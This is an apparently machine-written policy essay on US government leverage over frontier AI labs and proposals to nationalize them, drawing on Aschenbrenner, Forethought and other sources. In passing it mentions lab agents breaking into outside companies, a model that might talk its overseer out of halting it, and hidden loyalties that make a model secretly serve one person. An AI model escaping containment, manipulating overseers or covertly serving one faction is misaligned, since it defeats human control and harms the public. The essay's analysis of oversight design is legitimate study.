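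The reported limit on employees' access could slow labs down more, because they now use their best models for research. If a model makes research twice as fast, a lab that works without any AI for a month loses about two weeks of progress. If the model makes research ten times faster, the lab loses about 27 days. These are upper limits, since staff could still use older models. The objection is therefore modest in the conditions of late 2026 but would become serious in an intelligence explosion, when officials would also have the most reason to examine a model.

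Audits delay labs far less than suspensions do, because an evaluator can examine a lab's controls while work continues, without giving China a month's advantage. Better controls may even help in a race, because a lab that can't contain its own agents will probably struggle to keep out foreign spies. Competition with China is a reasonable argument against long, unpredictable delays, but a weak one against making the accord's four layers compulsory.

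### How much of the leverage is formal?

Most of the government's influence doesn't come from a legal duty on the labs, as the table shows.

| Source of leverage | Must a lab comply? | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on models | Yes, unless a court blocks them | Anthropic switched off two models |
| Review and approval of new models | No | OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 |
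| Government contracts | Only to keep the business | Anthropic lost Pentagon work but kept its two limits on military use |
| Chips and cloud computing | No, but the lab's suppliers may come under pressure | Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic, and a court blocked him |

These forms of pressure reinforce one another. TechTarget suggests that companies with federal contracts may feel they have to join the voluntary reviews. A lab that cooperates may get its model approved sooner and have a say in who receives it first. If a lab refuses, Commerce can threaten an export letter. The letter is the only item in the table that quickly changed what a lab sold to the public, so the informal pressure probably depends on it more than its single use suggests.

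The threat worked because it took effect quickly. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court for months, but the June letter cut off all its customers from its newest product within hours, and disobeying could have brought criminal penalties. Even a company that expected to win in court might prefer to negotiate, because it would lose sales every day until a judge ruled.

Energy and chips give the government less leverage over individual labs. New data centres need permits and grid connections, but states and local utilities control many of these. Withholding federal permits would also slow the construction that Washington wants in order to stay ahead of China. Making it harder for a lab to get chips would likewise make that lab less useful in a race. The June order does not restrict energy or chips as a penalty.

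The labs have some leverage too, because agencies want early access to the best models to defend their networks and only a few companies can provide it. Anthropic argued that suspending every model with a flaw as minor as the one in Fable 5 would stop new releases across the industry. Commerce can therefore credibly threaten one lab with a suspension of a few weeks, but a long suspension of all the labs would damage the American lead that the department was trying to protect.

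The government has the least control over models that companies never release. The June review begins when a lab plans to share a model with outsiders, and the suspension affected internal research only because it covered foreign employees. The accord's controls apply during training, but the companies run them and choose the auditors. A lab that kept its best model private and used it to automate its own research could make substantial progress towards superintelligence before any official had a legal right to examine the model.

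## Should governments take over the labs?

According to premise 5, private labs cannot secure, fund or govern superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner concludes that the government must take charge of it. But a government could do this in many ways, such as writing security rules for the labs, buying half of their shares, or moving their best researchers into one guarded compound.

### From customer to owner

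The table lists six forms of control, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | What the government can do | Who owns and runs the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buy models, negotiate terms and take its business elsewhere | Private owners |
| Regulator | Require tests, reports or security measures, and forbid some uses or releases | Private owners, within the law |
| Shareholder | Vote, perhaps appoint directors, and collect dividends | Private owners together with the state |
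| Soft nationalization | Combine contracts, rules, security clearances and shareholdings until the lab makes few important decisions alone | Mostly private owners, but officials have the last word |
| Consortium of contractors | Pay several labs and cloud companies to build one system to a government plan | Private owners, but the government directs the joint work |
| State-led project | Set the goals, staffing, security and pace of a single national programme | The state runs it and may also own it |

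The order isn't strict, since a regulator that can halt a training run has more power than a shareholder with 5 per cent and no board seat.

Some writers use "nationalization" for nearly all of these. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. By that definition, much of the American arms industry is nationalized too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* focuses on who holds the model, who can use it, and who decides whether to release it. These questions are more useful because a government can have the final say without owning any shares.

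In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with the AI labs to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He describes a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government, after the labs "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his). A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The venture would legally be a consortium of contractors, but it would work as a state-led project because it would have one team and one chain of command.

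### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner predicted that the Project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. It had not begun by early December 2026. The leading labs were still competing, and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power. Anthropic had sold shares to the public rather than come under government control.

He was more accurate about the mood in Washington. He expected officials to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after AI hacked critical systems by itself. In 2026, AI agents did break into outside companies, and the government responded with a safety accord and a task force. It had already suspended two models over a security flaw. In a draft bill, Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

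The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that soft nationalization was under way but that formal nationalization was not close. It expects the government to escalate in stages. Officials would first demand tests and reports, then make some training runs and releases depend on their permission, then draw the labs into classified work. They would seriously consider a seizure only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. The article lists four things that could speed this up:

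- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in hacking or biology.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or jump in ability.
- The armed forces come to depend on a lab's models.
- China makes a breakthrough.

Mythos arguably crossed the first threshold, and the government still chose voluntary reviews. This is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he also expected the government to act late. He notes that little happened at first after Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for just $6,000 in research funding, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941. A slow start in 2026 could therefore be followed by a crash programme in 2028, or by no programme at all.

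Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is inevitable, it should start early, while there is time to secure the labs and build an effective team. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this reasoning but doubts that a single project is inevitable. Two developers could both make a profit even at the very high training costs that are cited as a reason to expect only one. If a lab spends $100 billion and earns $250 billion, a second lab could spend the same, take half of the revenue and still make money. Governments can also pursue their security interests through contracts and partnerships with several labs.

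### Security, money and self-control

The risk of theft is the best reason for the government to step in. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. Aschenbrenner adds that a theft would make a lab's safety work pointless, because the thief could run the model without the lab's precautions.

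The government can help a lab without taking it over, by vetting its staff, warning it about spies and guarding its buildings, as it does for companies that make weapons. Anthropic already has a Top Secret clearance. Aschenbrenner thinks the labs would need much more invasive measures, including constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. No company in a commercial race would choose these measures by itself. Forethought suggests the government could require very high security and let the labs work out how to provide it, since they would have a huge financial incentive to comply.

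A single project has fewer systems to defend. If each of five labs has a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one lab loses its weights is 41 per cent. A single project with the same security would have a 10 per cent chance. But if government help cut each lab's risk to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one theft across the five separate labs would also be about 10 per cent.

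The single project would also attract more determined spies. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep the weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the motive to try harder. Katzke and Futerman point out that even wartime secrecy did not stop Soviet spies from getting key information from the Manhattan Project.

The need for funding is a much weaker reason for a takeover. Private investors have paid for frontier AI so far. Anthropic's share listing alone raised $81.3 billion, while the whole Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. If investors lose confidence, the government could lend money or guarantee loans without running the labs.

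The break-ins by the labs' agents in 2026 made the labs look less able to govern themselves. These accidents are a good argument for binding rules on testing and for officials who can enforce them, but they don't show that a government team would have contained the agents better. Premise 5 therefore supports more public authority over the labs, but gives much less support to merging them.

### One project or several?

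Forethought has compared the two arrangements factor by factor. The table summarizes its findings.

| Factor | Likely effect of a single project | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western labs | Less racing | Whether regulation could have slowed them anyway, and how far labs also compete to be safer |
| Racing between the US and China | Unclear | Whether pooled chips add more speed than bureaucracy removes, and whether China responds in kind |
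| Theft of model weights | Unclear | Whether better defences outweigh more determined attacks |
| Concentration of power | More concentrated | Whether the project's internal checks would hold |

The paper tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the last row, but it calls this very uncertain. It also suggests that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are.

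The first row is the clearest benefit. The director of a single project can order a halt if its newest model proves dangerous, but a lab can't easily stop while four competitors carry on. The project would still have a foreign competitor, though. The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives an idea of how much a merger might help. Under the assumptions that gave two hostile teams a 50 per cent chance of disaster, the winner's safety level is 1/(n × e), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Five commercial labs with an enmity of 0.4 run the same 50 per cent risk as two states with an enmity of 1. In the model, a merger makes the race safer only if it doesn't make the remaining competitors much more hostile.

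Pooling chips would probably speed up research, since five labs would no longer train five similar models. The effect on the American lead is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and merges five equal labs, and the reorganization stops all work for six months, cutting the lead to two months. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, the merged project then works about 2.2 times as fast as one lab did and regains the lost six months of lead in about five months. Two years after the merger began, its lead equals about 24 months of progress at one lab's speed.

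That result assumes China does nothing in response. If China merged its labs at the same time, with the same delay and the same gain in speed, the American lead would still equal eight months of progress at the old pace. At the new pace, China could make that much progress in less than four months, so the merger would leave the Americans less time to pause for safety work. Forethought adds that a government that had merged its labs to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even if the merger had lengthened its lead.

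The United States could also lose ideas and people in a merger. Adam Thierer makes this argument in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, and warns that officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. Nobody knows which methods would make superintelligence safe, and five labs can try five methods. A rich government project could also try several, as the Manhattan Project did when it built different kinds of plant to make bomb material because nobody knew which would succeed. But the director of such a project could end any of these efforts, whereas a private lab can continue as long as it finds investors.

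Some researchers might refuse to work under constant surveillance, and Katzke and Futerman list this among the drawbacks of extreme security. A secret military project would also probably exclude some of the many foreigners who work at frontier labs.

China's behaviour offers some evidence here, because Beijing could take over a lab more easily than Washington could. According to an article in The Cairo Review, Beijing has preferred to steer its labs through computing power, data rules, government purchases and technical standards. The article argues that a nationalized Chinese lab could lose its best engineers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computers. Alternatively, Beijing may not expect superintelligence soon and so see no need for a takeover.

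### Who would control the project?

Aschenbrenner thinks democratic government is the only institution with a record of handling such power. He observes that the American military could already seize control of the country, and that nobody would try to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear arsenals. Americans rely instead on elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders.

These checks depend on people who can refuse orders. A general who wants to stage a coup needs officers and soldiers. Aschenbrenner warns that the head of a private lab might overthrow the government without the help of the lab's employees, because AI would by then do most of their work. A president or project director with the same AI would need just as little help, so this automation also weakens the checks on a government.

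Katzke and Futerman argue on similar grounds that an American superintelligence could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. If the system could defeat foreign armies, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else at home. Katzke and Futerman think the system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. Designing it that way would require political philosophers and lawmakers as well as engineers, and they would have little time in a secret race. Katzke and Futerman aren't sure that any design could keep so much power accountable. They write that if none could, "enlightened despotism" might be the best remaining outcome.

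Forethought thinks several labs would offer more protection than one. Engineers at one lab have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing at another, such as a hidden loyalty that makes a model secretly serve one person. Competing labs also have to sell good models to stay in business, so the public gets access to powerful AI. The White House has limited attention, so it can't work as closely with five labs as with one.

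That protection could fail if one lab pulled so far ahead that its rivals could no longer match or check it. Forethought suggests forcing the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell its competitors the weights of models that took a tenth as much effective computing power to train. These rules would limit private power without a merger, but every copy of the weights would give spies another target.

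Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports the worry about concentrated power. The company could keep its limits on weapons and surveillance because it had other customers and could go to court. In a state-led project, those limits would last only as long as officials wanted them. Some people would welcome that, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But voters could hold a president accountable for the project only if they knew what it was doing. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders.

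Secrecy could also make the project less safe. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and published its conclusions. A military project might refuse such access or classify the results. Competing labs also publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals, and a project without domestic rivals would lose that motive.

### Rules for a state-led project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does. Several come from the nuclear industry.

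The most detailed proposals cover how to halt a training run. Any technical employee who suspected an imminent danger could halt a run immediately through a designated colleague. While on duty, this colleague would have no contact with the model, which might otherwise talk them out of it. The employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line.

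Restarting would be harder, because the researchers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe. A board of civilian experts would then have to approve it by a supermajority. The board would vote before each large training run, before the project used the new model for its own research, and whenever someone wanted to give the model more access to data or computers. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each step, because people who want a project to continue may underestimate its dangers. Employees who disagreed with a decision could appeal anonymously through a representative.

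Congress would give the board its powers by law. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing its members roughly the way the United States fills the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, with no more than three from the same party. If an AGI board followed this rule and needed four out of five votes, the president's party could not approve a dangerous step alone.

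Still, the president would nominate the board's members and could seek out loyalists. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposals, and Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became powerful enough. The board could refuse to approve a training run, but it would have no troops to enforce a refusal.

The safeguards would also make it harder to win a race. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone could yet write a convincing safety case for models far beyond today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. She sees one advantage in centralization here, which is that a single project could set one standard for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic lab would overtake it. But a Chinese lab might still overtake it, and the government would probably have created the project because it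 feared that.

### The bomb or the power grid?

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a state-led AI project, and it shows how quickly a government can turn a scientific idea into a weapon. But when it began, there was no existing business to take over, and the government was the only possible customer. AI labs already have a large civilian business, and private investors have paid for most of their work. A government that took over the labs would have to serve their customers, drop them or hand them to somebody else.

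American nuclear policy is also stricter than what Aschenbrenner proposes. Companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. The equivalent rule for AI might forbid labs from holding the weights of their own best models. Aschenbrenner concedes that his Project would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

Electricity is a precedent for a different policy. It transformed armies as well as factories, but the United States never reserved it for the government. Most Americans buy their power from private utilities, state commissions regulate the prices, and military bases buy electricity too. The federal government built some of the system itself, for example through the Tennessee Valley Authority, founded in 1933. Britain and France nationalized their power companies in the 1940s, but anyone could still use the electricity. Katzke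 and Futerman cite an article by Ding and Allan Dafoe that compares AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology with military effects.

Neither comparison fits perfectly. A spy could copy an AI model onto a hard drive, and the model could help design its successor, neither of which is true of a power station. AI also has everyday uses, such as accounting, that a bomb doesn't. Which comparison is better depends largely on premise 2. If AI gives countries power by spreading through their economies, a state monopoly would probably slow them down. If the first superintelligence could disarm every other state, few people would want a company to own it.

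Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time, rejected the nuclear comparison in 2026. The Cairo Review reports that he recommends his company's chips to his family but "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". He had a financial interest in rejecting the comparison, but he was right that the chips also run video games and medical scanners. The article adds that the comparison may encourage the government takeover that people use it to predict. When the heads of American labs compare AI to nuclear weapons, Chinese officials may conclude that the labs are part of a weapons programme and pull their own labs closer to the state.

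The government eventually let private companies run nuclear power stations under a strict regulator, but it kept control of the weapons. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow a similar path once the most dangerous period has passed. He also points to Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used what it had learned to build the 707 airliner. Civilian and military uses may be harder to separate in AI because the same model can repair a company's software or attack it. The government could compromise by limiting its project to training and testing the most powerful models and letting private companies adapt and sell slightly weaker ones. Forethought gives this as an example of a central project with limited power.

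### To win, to stop or to share

People who want to nationalize AI have different aims, and a design that suits one aim can defeat another.

| Aim | What the government has to control | A design that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Win a race | Chips, researchers and secrets | A consortium or state-led project |
| Slow or stop a race | Every large data centre, including those of labs it doesn't own | A regulator that can halt training anywhere, together with agreements abroad |
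| Share the wealth | Part of the profits | A tax, or shares without votes |

Buying one lab would not stop the others. A government that bought every lab in its country would still need an agreement with its foreign rivals. A project the government had created to win the race would also be a poor tool for slowing down, because its budget and its leaders' careers would depend on speed.

Much of the American debate in 2026 was about wealth. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies would pay the tax in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) says the plan aims to let the government block harmful decisions, through voting shares and equal representation on each board, and to give the public a large part of the profits. The article praises both aims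 but favours a different way of reaching them.

At OpenAI's March valuation, half of the company would have been worth about $426 billion, or roughly $1,250 for each American. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of that each year would give each person about $50. The payments would become large only if the labs' value grew many times over, as it might if they automated much of the economy.

The idea of a public stake crossed party lines. CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes President Trump as saying that some of his and Sanders's economic views "aren't that far apart". Trump's government had already agreed to take stakes in companies such as Intel, U.S. Steel and Westinghouse, according to Meyerson (2026). But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed government stakes. Fortune (2026) reports that he blamed the labs' leaders for the plan's popularity, saying they had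 advertised AI's dangers without explaining its benefits.

Meyerson, a democratic socialist, supports public ownership but doubts that Trump's version would serve the public. He quotes his mentor Michael Harrington, who said that "any idiot can nationalize a company" and that the hard part is to socialize it. Thierer opposes every version and would use broad taxes and general regulations instead. His alternative would do less for people who want a seat on the board, but it is simpler if the only aim is to share wealth, because a tax can raise money without making officials responsible for a lab's decisions.

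The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants a complete takeover. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs must not control. When readers of the October article thought he was proposing a bailout, he replied with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). In the subtitle, he suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". That would conflict with the Constitution, which requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. A president would probably also need authority from Congress to seize the labs. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman needed such authority to take over the country's steel mills, even during the Korean War.

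Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming part of the "Security State". Nationalization by itself wouldn't change that, because the government that took over the labs would also run the security agencies. Someone who shares his concern would need a form of nationalization that keeps the labs away from the military, which is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's Project.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that if the labs fail financially, the US should take them over and run them as a public service, with models aligned with democratic values instead of profit. The stock market didn't reject Anthropic in November, although OpenAI had postponed its own listing by September.

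The labs' leaders have asked for more government involvement but not for a takeover. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying in March that it "might be better" if AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that in September Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the state involved to protect them from lawsuits and support their finances. Karp's company also competes for government money, so he isn't neutral. But his accusation raises a real concern, because in any buyout taxpayers could take on the labs' debts and legal liabilities along with their models.

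A government that owns shares may also regulate the labs less strictly, as Daily Maverick (2026) warns. Kalash suggests small, non-voting stakes, with the returns going into a separate fund rather than the general budget. This might keep officials from relying on the money. But if the fund sent every citizen a cheque that rose and fell with the labs' profits, a president who paused AI development would be cutting every voter's income.
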